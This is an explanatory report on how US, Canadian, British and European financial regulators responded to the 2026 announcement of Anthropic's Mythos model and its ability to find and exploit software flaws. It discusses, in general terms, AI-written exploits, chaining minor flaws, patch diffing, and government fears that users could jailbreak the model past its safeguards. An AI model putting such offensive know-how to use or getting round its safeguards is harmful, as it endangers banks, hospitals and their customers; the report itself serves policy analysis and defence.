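# How financial, telecom, energy and health regulators respond to announcements of new frontier AI capabilities

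## Who are the sector regulators, and what are they reacting to?

A sector regulator is a public body that supervises one industry, such as banking, telecoms, energy or health. It may license firms, inspect them or write rules for them to keep the industry sound and its services running. Although sector regulators' job is not to regulate AI, it became a pressing concern for them on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), a model that could find and exploit flaws in the software on which banks, hospitals and power grids depend. On the same day, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of several large banks to discuss the model.

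### Bodies that know firms and bodies that know models

The clearest examples of sector regulators come from banking. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises large banks. The Bank of England has both roles in the UK, and the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the most significant banks in the euro area. Other bodies, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the US and Ofcom in the UK, regulate phone networks. Much of what these regulators want from a firm is called operational resilience, the ability to keep essential services running through a disruption and to recover from it. For a bank's operational resilience, a flood, a botched software update and an AI-assisted break-in are much the same problem, because in each case customers can't get at their money and the bank has to restore service.

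An AI-specific institution is a public body that tests, studies or regulates AI itself. The American one, formerly called CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests their models for dangers in areas such as hacking and biosecurity, and helps industry write voluntary standards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities.

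The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a government research organisation. It studies advanced AI and informs ministers and officials, who decide what to do.

The EU AI Office is different because it can enforce the law. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, almost four months before these powers took effect. The powers apply only to providers of general-purpose models, not to companies that deploy high-risk AI systems, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

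So an AI institution may get to examine a model before its release, but it has no authority to tell a bank to fix its servers. A bank supervisor has that authority, or something close to it, but its powers stop for the most part at the firms it supervises, and few AI developers are among them. The British government relied on both kinds of body within eight days of the announcement. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, cited AISI's tests of Mythos as the reason for alarm and told companies that regulators would issue advice for their own sectors. (Liz Kendall was the technology secretary and Dan Jarvis the security minister.)

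### What Anthropic announced on 7 April

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no fix for it exists. Besides finding a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break into a system or disrupt it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* therefore treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate capabilities. The remedy for a vulnerability is a patch, a corrected version of the software, which protects only those who have installed it.

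Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), was strong at both parts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic published details of a few that already had patches, and Mythos had found nearly all of those without human steering. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

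*Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a client memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the hacking skill, which the company had not set out to build, "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. For a regulator this may be the most important detail in the announcement, because it suggests that any company that makes a model better at coding in general will also make it better at hacking.

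Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's security researchers worried most that the model could turn flaws into exploits and then combine the pieces into complete attacks. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

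Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that the people who maintain important software could find and fix its flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Eleven partners joined Anthropic at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, which included no phone company, power utility or hospital. Anthropic partly filled these gaps on 2 June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the new industries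 included power, water, healthcare and communications.

In the same post, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, on 9 June, it released a model of this class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public got Fable 5, which passes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, while vetted users got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of product management said the company now felt more confident in its guardrails.

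The US government was less confident. In mid-June it imposed export controls on both models, fearing that hostile users could "jailbreak" them, or trick them into bypassing their safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it about two weeks later, after the government had relaxed the controls. The split between a public and a restricted version continued with the upgraded models of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its advanced hacking capabilities for qualifying security professionals.

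The regulators' problem therefore changed within nine weeks. In April they were reacting to a model that about 50 organisations could use. By mid-June they had to consider one that Anthropic had put on general sale, and how well its safeguards would hold.

### Why a bank that never uses the model should worry

Banning Mythos from its offices would not make a bank safer, because the danger is that somebody else might use such a model to attack the bank's software, most of which is not the bank's own. Banks, phone networks, hospitals and utilities run on many of the same operating systems and free, open-source components. For example, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Before the flaw was repaired, an attacker could have used it to put up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine to customers, even if the bank had never heard of wolfSSL.

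Sharing also helps defenders, since one good patch can protect everybody. But flaws now turn up faster than people can fix them. In a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos flagged an estimated 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the 22 May follow-up post to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, nearly all of them at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. By then Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

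That last number looks worse than it is, because the maintainers were still early in the 90 days that security researchers customarily allow before publishing a flaw, and some had probably issued fixes without announcing them. Still, serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up.

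When a patch comes out, the bank needs a complete inventory of its devices and applications to find the flawed component. It also needs trained staff to test and install the patch, and a way to check that no machine has been missed. In April, Sullivan & Cromwell warned clients to expect more patches than usual and to speed up this process. Writing exploits has already become faster. Axios reported that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

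This is what people in the field mean by less time to patch. Once a flaw is public, firms need to install the fix before somebody writes a working exploit, which used to take a skilled person some time. Canada's banking regulator gave the same reason for its concern, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). But a bank can't install every patch at once, because an untested patch can also bring down a payment system, which would concern the supervisor just as much.

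### What a regulator can do, from weakest to strongest

Regulators can use a range of instruments to get firms to act, and these differ greatly in what they require firms to do.

1. A private call or message. An official contacts one firm or a few, out of public view. The firm has no new legal duty, though it would be an unusual bank that ignored its own supervisor. In April Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) sent bank technology chiefs an email warning about Mythos, which came to light only in July through an access-to-information release, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.
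2. A convening. The regulator calls in the heads of the firms it supervises at short notice. They are expected to turn up and listen, and the meeting itself creates no duty beyond that. The one in Washington on 7 April produced no rule, no written record and no public statement, as Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* points out. Its author, Ovais Rehman Shah, argues that such a meeting can have legal consequences all the same: if one of the banks later suffered a serious breach, its shareholders could claim that the directors had ignored a direct warning. No court has ruled on the question.
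3. An advisory. This is a published notice that describes a threat and suggests measures without creating new duties. The British open letter of 15 April worked in this way, although ministers and not a regulator signed it. Kendall and Jarvis urged boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and to sign up for a free government alert service. A company could read the letter and do nothing.
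4. A supervisory letter. The regulator writes to the firms it supervises and states what it expects of them under existing rules, sometimes with a deadline. The law stays the same, but the firm now owes its supervisor an answer. On 7 July the ECB asked bank chief executives to assess their vulnerabilities and draw up action plans, and banks had until 31 October to submit them, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats* (2026).
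5. A formal warning. An authority uses a legal power to declare publicly that a risk threatens the system as a whole. This puts governments and other regulators on notice, and gives an individual firm no new task. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's entire financial system, has such a power. It and the Bank of England both issued reports on the risks of frontier AI to finance in early July, as PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports.
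6. A binding rule. Firms have to comply, whether or not they agree. US bank regulators adopted one in 2021 that obliges banks to notify them of serious computer incidents, after years of informal coordination. A rule made in haste has its own costs: Shah's article in Notice & Comment recalls that the US issued emergency cybersecurity directives for pipelines after a 2021 ransomware attack and then spent two years revising them.
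7. Enforcement. The regulator orders a particular firm to put something right, or penalises it for breaking a rule. The firm must obey the order or pay the penalty, unless it can get a court to overturn it. Enforcement needs an existing duty to enforce, and a penalty usually comes after the damage.

This ranking is by legal force, and the fifth place is debatable. A formal warning carries more public weight than a supervisory letter but requires less of any given bank. Weaker measures are generally faster, since an official can make a phone call in an afternoon and a rule can take years. A regulator can also start with a weaker measure and move to stronger ones. The ECB was already telling banks in May to fix flaws faster (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*), about six weeks before it sent the letter.

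The recommended measures are not new. Sullivan & Cromwell told clients that none of its advice was new, Anthropic wrote the same of its own list, and the British ministers asked for the cyber hygiene they would have recommended against ordinary hackers. A regulator that already has rules on patching and access controls may therefore not need a new one for Mythos. It can send firms a letter telling them to do what they should already have been doing, and to do it faster.

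### Early warning and response

A sector regulator might do two jobs after a capability announcement, which is a public statement by a laboratory or evaluator that a model can do something new that matters for safety or security.

Early warning means firms learn of a danger and understand it while they still have time to act. A regulator adds something if it reaches firms before the public announcement, reaches those that weren't paying attention, or can tell them what the new capability means for their own systems. Passing on the news is not enough, since any bank executive could have read Anthropic's post on 7 April. One rough measure is the response lag, the number of days between the announcement and the regulator's first documented action, which was zero for the American bank meeting. Outsiders can count only actions that have become public, so they could not have counted OSFI's email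 until July. The lag also doesn't measure whether firms learned anything they could use.

Response means that firms then act on the danger in a coordinated way. They have to find the affected systems, patch the most important ones first, share what they discover with each other, and keep services running if an attack gets through. Evidence of response includes what firms did, by what date, and whether anyone checked. A regulator can do one job well and the other badly. The ECB sent its letter 91 days after the Mythos announcement, which is slow for a warning, but the letter gave every bank that received it a deadline for submitting a plan.

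## What did US financial authorities do after the Mythos announcement?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held the 7 April meeting with bank chiefs at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. They did not announce it, and the public learned of it from the press two days later. The quieter steps that followed were a speech, a risk report, a pause in some examinations of the biggest banks, and two letters from New York's state regulator.

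### The meeting at the Treasury

According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the chief executives included Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Regulators class all the summoned banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at one could spread through the financial system. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his staff could already try the model through Project Glasswing.

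People who spoke to reporters anonymously supplied these names and the fullest description of the message, which was that Mythos and similar models could bring new cyber risks and that banks should be taking precautions. Some of them thought Powell's presence was significant and told Bloomberg it showed a concern for the financial system, unconnected with the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic. The administration was fighting the company in court at the time because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk.

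Officials confirmed much less. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, acknowledged the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that the bankers were in town that day anyway and that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury, along with Jay Powell". Bessent and Powell then went through the cyber risks to make sure the banks knew of them. In the remarks that Reuters and Bloomberg quoted, Hassett did not name the bankers or describe any specific measure that officials had asked them to take. The Treasury did not respond to reporters, and the Fed declined to comment.

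Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile without a written record of what the company promised.

Officials could act on the day of the announcement partly because they had advance warning. Anthropic has said that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, and an unnamed source told Reuters that the company had briefed senior officials and important industry figures before the release. It also helped that many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the biggest lenders. The Treasury and the Fed deserve credit for using the opportunity, although the government learned of the danger from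 the developer.

The lack of any written record has since prompted a proposal for a formal procedure. It also meant that banks not at the meeting, which included almost all American banks, had nothing official to read. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, alone supervised 961 banks in September 2025, and 695 of them had less than $1 billion in assets, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

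The OCC has routine ways to reach these smaller banks. It passes on other agencies' alerts, holds meetings for groups such as chief information security officers, and works with FS-ISAC, a centre through which financial firms share warnings. It is unclear whether the OCC used any of these to warn small banks about Mythos in April.

### A speech, a risk report and a trial

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), that Bessent and Powell had convened the largest banks to discuss Mythos. She called that kind of discussion "extremely beneficial". Bowman gave the speech on 27 April at a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main federal financial regulators under the Treasury secretary to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole. The speech is usually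 dated 1 May, when the Fed published it.

In the speech, Bowman described a model that could help a bank find its own weaknesses or help an attacker exploit them. She gave banks no instructions, but said that the Fed would consider "effective supervisory approaches" as it learned more, and promised regular communication about new risks. She also reported that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos. A bank without access has to wait for somebody else to find the holes in its software, while a competitor in Project Glasswing can use the model to search its own.

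Much of Bowman's speech was about making supervision lighter. She wanted examiners to concentrate on the problems that cause banks to fail, and to let banks adopt AI more freely. On 17 April, ten days after the Mythos announcement, the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had revised their guidance on how banks should check the mathematical models they rely on. The new version does not cover generative AI or AI agents because, Bowman said, such new technologies may need a different approach. She expected banks to rely on their other risk-management practices in the meantime. The guidance deals with AI that a bank uses, whereas the Mythos problem is about AI that somebody else uses against the bank. Still, American supervisors were already easing their oversight when the warning arrived, and the later disputes all stem from that.

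The OCC's own written warning was mild. Its spring report on risks to banks, the *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026), has a short passage on AI and cybersecurity among longer ones on subjects such as credit and office property. According to this passage, AI "lowers the barrier to entry for threat actors" and makes it possible to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly. The OCC recommended timely patching and multifactor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with more than a password.

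The passage in the OCC's report does not name Mythos. Its closest reference is a remark that "increasingly advanced AI tools" are coming to market to help with cybersecurity, and that banks would do well to understand their benefits and risks. Most of the report's data stop at the end of 2025, which could partly excuse the omission, but the OCC did include several documents from April. A security officer at a small bank who had missed the news about Mythos would not have learned from this passage that anything unusual had happened that month. The advice was sound but familiar. Patching was the useful part against this particular threat, because multifactor authentication does little against an exploit that bypasses the login.

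Meanwhile, the OCC was trying out Mythos itself, according to one unnamed person cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, a Bloomberg report of 20 May (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear from the report whether the agency was testing its own systems or learning what the model could do, and the OCC declined to comment. Either kind of trial could be valuable, since an examiner who has watched Mythos work can better judge whether a bank's defences are adequate, but banks can learn from it only what the OCC chooses to tell them.

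### The paused examinations

According to that report, the Fed and the OCC were pausing some cyber-related examinations of the largest banks. In an examination, a supervisor's staff ask for documents, check what the bank tells them and can require it to fix any problems they find. Examinations are the main way supervisors learn whether a bank has done what it promised.

The people who described the pause to Noonan and colleagues said it happened because banks needed time to strengthen their systems and because both banks and regulators were still testing the new technology. They added that examiners were still in touch with the banks about cyber issues and that a delay did not mean less oversight. After several weeks with Mythos, the early alarm inside the big banks had turned into "a long to-do list". Dimon said he thought JPMorgan had hundreds of people working on it full time.

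There were good practical reasons not to keep to the old examination plan. Security staff have to find documents and answer questions during an examination, and in May banks needed them most for patching. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, said in *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) that "most institutions have nothing built to absorb this volume" of flaws, and that nobody is clearly responsible for deciding how quickly to fix each one. An examination on the old plan might also have checked the wrong things. In the same article, Jay Kaplan, who runs the security-testing company Synack, argued that annual assessments tied to a compliance calendar no longer match the way attacks happen. Kaplan's company sells the alternative, but his point applies to an examination that supervisors had planned before anyone outside Anthropic knew what Mythos could do.

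The case against the pause is that a supervisor who stops examining a bank has to rely on the bank's own account of its progress. A bank under pressure may fix only the flaws that are easy to fix or that its executives have heard of, and an outsider is more likely to notice the rest. The pause also applied to the largest banks, where a successful attack would do the most damage. Noonan and colleagues did not report when the examinations would resume or which ones the regulators had put off.

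Few people have publicly defended or criticised the pause. Noonan and colleagues quoted no critic of it and no named official defending it. Bowman's assurance that regulators would keep focusing on critical developments was not about the pause, though it appears to defend it when quoted in The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. Bowman said this on 27 April, more than three weeks before the pause became public.

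Critics have specifically attacked the wider relaxation of bank supervision, which began before Mythos. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed narrowing the definition of the "unsafe or unsound" practices that examiners may act against. Bloomberg's *Trump Bank Exam Changes Leave Some Risks Unwatched, Critics Say* (2025) reported the objection that examiners who focus on a bank's core financial risks may miss others, such as money laundering. The Miami Herald also reports the opposite view, that examiners had become too absorbed in processes and minor issues.

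The pause is easier to defend than the wider relaxation, provided it was short. It is sensible to let security teams work undisturbed for a few weeks or months and then examine what they have done. If examinations did not resume, or resumed with fewer examiners and less authority, regulators would have permanently eased their oversight of banks in response to a temporary emergency. The published reports don't establish which happened.

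### New York's two letters

The New York Department of Financial Services, however, sent two letters to the firms under its cybersecurity regulation on 21 May, the day after the news of the pause and 44 days after the Mythos announcement. The department supervises banks with a New York charter, the New York branches of foreign banks, insurers, and companies with a state virtual-currency licence. *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the letters' contents.

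The first letter is an advisory to chief information security officers about frontier models. The department asked firms to update the risk assessments that its regulation already obliges them to make, and then to consider four kinds of improvement:

- Patching: reconsider how they rank known vulnerabilities, and shorten the time they take to fix them.
- Suppliers: identify the outside companies they depend on most, check those companies' software, and tell them specifically what they must fix.
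- Their own code: test software that AI has written, with a human involved, before putting it into use.
- Monitoring: make sure that their logs and alerts are good enough to catch suspicious activity quickly, and review their backups and plans for restoring critical operations.

The second letter is longer and covers any period of heightened threat, whether caused by a war or a new AI model. Some of its suggestions would make a break-in harder, such as closing unnecessary network ports and dividing a network into segments so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. The department also wanted firms to prepare for break-ins that succeed, by testing whether and how quickly they could restore critical systems from backups and by deciding in advance how they would communicate during a long outage. These preparations may be the most important for operational resilience, because no firm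 can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

The department created no new legal duties with either letter. Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) adds that the right measures depend on each firm's circumstances, and neither law firm mentions a deadline. Both law firms nevertheless advised their clients to act on the letters. The department has a history of following its guidance with enforcement, and Davis Wright Tremaine told clients to expect examiners to ask how they had weighed each recommendation. A firm that had not updated its risk assessment would have an awkward time explaining why. (The department has also acquired powers over AI developers themselves, under a separate state law.)

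The letters fall somewhere between an advisory and a supervisory letter. Unlike the Treasury meeting, they gave the department's firms, including small ones, a specific list that a security officer could take to the board. The timing was better than 44 days suggests, because the department warned that models with these abilities were not yet widely available but might be soon, and Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale 19 days later. That is enough time to speed up patching of internet-facing systems, but not nearly enough to replace old software or renegotiate a supplier's contract.

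### The argument in Congress

The White House had planned its own response, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but postponed it because he worried it might hinder AI development. The order came out on 2 June. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), the order gave Treasury Secretary Bessent 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central body to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm which ones are real, and help distribute patches in order of priority. Participation would be voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

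This was a large job for the Treasury, and the government already had an agency for such work, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). When Representative Michael McCaul asked why CISA was not in charge, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest threats involving AI came through financial gain, and that CISA would work with the Treasury anyway.

Senator Mark Warner raised a different objection at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on 3 June. He told Bessent that a purely voluntary arrangement would put the banking system at risk, and called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent denied that it had been watered down, saying that the only change was to cut the clearinghouse deadline from 90 days to 30 and that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety. He also said that the large banks had the strongest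 cybersecurity departments and that other industries could learn from them. That may be true of JPMorgan, but it offers little reassurance about banks with only a handful of technology staff.

On the same day, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent and accused the Treasury of weakening supervision just as attacks were becoming easier (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She wrote that after Mythos, Bessent and the banking agencies had kept to their deregulatory plans, and had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and asked Anthropic for access to the model. The committee's press release, *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026), described the financial system as "dangerously exposed" as a result.

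On staffing, Warren cited an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Fed would cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. She added that CISA, which scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses, had lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025. Both sets of cuts predate Mythos. The letter gives reason to expect harm, since fewer examiners can examine less, but it does not connect the cuts to any particular breach or any flaw that a bank failed to fix. It also leaves out the paused examinations, which Bloomberg had reported two weeks earlier and which would have been her most direct example.

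Warren's letter also objects to the proposed definition of an unsafe practice, under which examiners could act on a weakness only if it was likely to cause a bank material financial harm. The OCC and the FDIC accept that poor cybersecurity can qualify. Warren argues that it is hard to show that a flaw is "likely" to cause harm when someone has discovered it but no attacker has yet used it. Most of the flaws Mythos finds are of this kind. A bank might have hundreds of them, each with a small chance of leading to disaster, and an examiner who had to prove that any one of them was likely to cause harm could find it difficult to demand faster fixes.

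Warren asked eight questions and requested answers by 16 June. They included whether Mythos had changed the Treasury's advice on the proposed definition, and what the department had done to prepare banks for attacks that use zero-day vulnerabilities. No Treasury reply appears to be public. Bessent came closest to answering in his testimony on 3 June, but he discussed the executive order, not examiners. In a Senate Banking Committee release on 8 June, Warren complained that the order made the review of AI models "entirely optional" and called on Bessent to testify about his plans.

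### From July to December

In the most concrete federal step after June, the banking agencies coordinated how they handle highly sensitive examination materials. To examine a bank's defences, supervisors collect documents that would be very useful to an attacker. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives as examples network diagrams and the detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Someone who broke into a regulator could steal these documents for many banks at once.

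On 16 July the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC agreed on a common way to handle highly sensitive bank documents. Bank managers now identify the documents they consider highly sensitive, and examiners may read these at the bank instead of copying them to government systems. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), the agencies also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them. These measures remove one reasonable objection to cyber examinations in a period of heightened threat. The agreement is also the FDIC's clearest action in the episode, apart from its part in the April guidance.

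Other measures continued the move towards lighter supervision. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on 28 September Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould said he was limiting the number of days examiners could spend at the banks they oversee. The Financial Stability Oversight Council met the next day. The Treasury's summary, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), mentions household finances, fraud and the agencies' efforts to simplify supervision. Technological innovation came up in a general update on the quarter, but the summary has no item on AI and cyber risk. The council had hosted Bowman's speech on that subject in April and discussed AI's effects on finance in July.

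The Fed's survey for its spring stability report offers limited evidence of growing unease about AI among people in the markets. *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that half of those surveyed named AI as a risk, up from 30 percent six months earlier, which is a smaller rise than its title claims. The survey covered only about 20 people, and their worries included high share prices and heavy borrowing to build data centres as well as hacking.

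In November the OCC addressed AI again with a framework for its examiners, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses a September executive order's term for ordinary AI. The framework covers banks' own use of AI, for example in lending decisions, payments or customer service. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it sets no new expectations for banks and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework could help an examiner ask sensible questions about a bank's chatbot, but it gives no guidance on how fast the bank should patch its servers now that attackers may have a model like Mythos.

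Outside banking, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stock markets and brokers, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives. Neither appears to have published a warning or a set of expectations about Mythos by early December. Bowman said in April that SEC staff were helping with an international report on sound practices for AI in finance, but that report is also mainly about how firms use AI.

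## How did financial supervisors in other countries respond?

Financial supervisors outside the United States put more of their response in writing than US supervisors did. Canadian and Australian supervisors published advice for firms in April, and British authorities followed in May. The main European documents did not come out until July, but Europe asked the most of its largest banks. None of these documents created a new rule, and only the ECB's set a deadline for firms to submit anything.

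### The European warning

The General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) adopted a warning about frontier AI on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The ESRB brings together the ECB, national central banks, European and national supervisors, the European Commission and independent experts, but does not supervise banks itself.

The 2010 EU regulation that governs the ESRB gives it two main instruments, recommendations and warnings. Authorities that receive a recommendation must take the particular measures it contains or explain why they haven't. A warning draws attention to a significant risk and requires no reply. The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) is "of a general nature", so it singles out no country or institution, and it sets no deadline.

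The warning still has some force, mostly because many of the board's members are the authorities that supervise Europe's banks, insurers and markets. A national supervisor that kept treating cyber risk as minor would have to explain why it had disregarded a warning from a board it belongs to.

The ESRB's General Board raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The first meeting was on 24 March (ESRB, *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting*, 2026), two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. In the ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), the board judged that broader economic and financial risks had abated after news of a memorandum to end the war in the Middle East, but it described the capabilities of frontier models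 as "a structural increase in systemic cyber risk".

The board's main evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note published with the warning, cites an AISI test called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first scouting to complete takeover. A human would need an estimated 20 hours to finish it. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 percent of it on average, and the newest could finish it. The ESRB conceded that there was little data yet on what such models do outside the laboratory.

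### More flaws and less time to fix them

The ESRB begins by arguing that serious vulnerabilities in widely used software used to be found fairly rarely, because finding one took skilled specialists a lot of work. Banks designed their patching around this slow pace. They assess each flaw by its severity, how likely somebody is to exploit it and how much damage that would do, then fix the worst ones immediately and leave the rest for later.

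Frontier models could overwhelm this system by finding far more flaws, because someone has to take the time to assess each one against the particular systems it affects. The assessments also become less reliable, because a model can chain together several minor flaws, which a bank might reasonably have put off fixing, into a serious attack.

Meanwhile, banks have less time to patch their software. According to the ESRB, writing a working exploit used to take human experts days or weeks, and a frontier model can do it in minutes or hours. An attacker can also compare the patched software with the old version, work out what the flaw was, and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the patch. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which a bank would need to get a patch working in a critical system before an attacker could exploit the flaw in this way.

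This forces banks to choose between staying exposed and patching hastily. Suppose a bank can safely test and install 20 urgent patches a week, but 50 start arriving each week. After four weeks, 120 patches are waiting, and attackers may already have exploits for many of the flaws. The bank could clear the backlog by testing less, but then one bad patch might bring down its payment system. The ESRB cited the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world, to show how expensive a failure in shared software can be. The incident is estimated to have cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

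A bank can sometimes avoid this choice by automating some of its testing or hiring more people to do it. It can also isolate a vulnerable system from the rest of its network until the patch is ready, as Canada's supervisor recommends. But all of these measures cost money, and a bank can't just disconnect the system that processes its customers' payments.

The last step in the argument extends the risk from one bank to the whole financial system. Financial stability has depended on successful attacks being rare and seldom simultaneous. But banks use many of the same cloud providers and open-source components, so a single flaw can expose many banks at once. The ESRB was especially concerned about the systems that settle payments and securities trades, because banks can't easily switch to alternatives. It also feared that repeated outages, even short ones, could lead people to move their money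 elsewhere.

The note includes three hypothetical scenarios, but the ESRB didn't assign probabilities to them. In the mildest, criminals use frontier models to attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Most of the banks suffer only minor losses, but the authorities have to wind up or rescue one of them, and some of the cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt. The financial system as a whole withstands the attacks.

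### Three kinds of inequality

The ESRB also argued that frontier models widen three inequalities, which it calls asymmetries.

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and the only prominent one based in the EU is Mistral, in France. European banks therefore can't count on getting the newest models to defend themselves. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) called for measures to give the EU "adequate and proportionate access".

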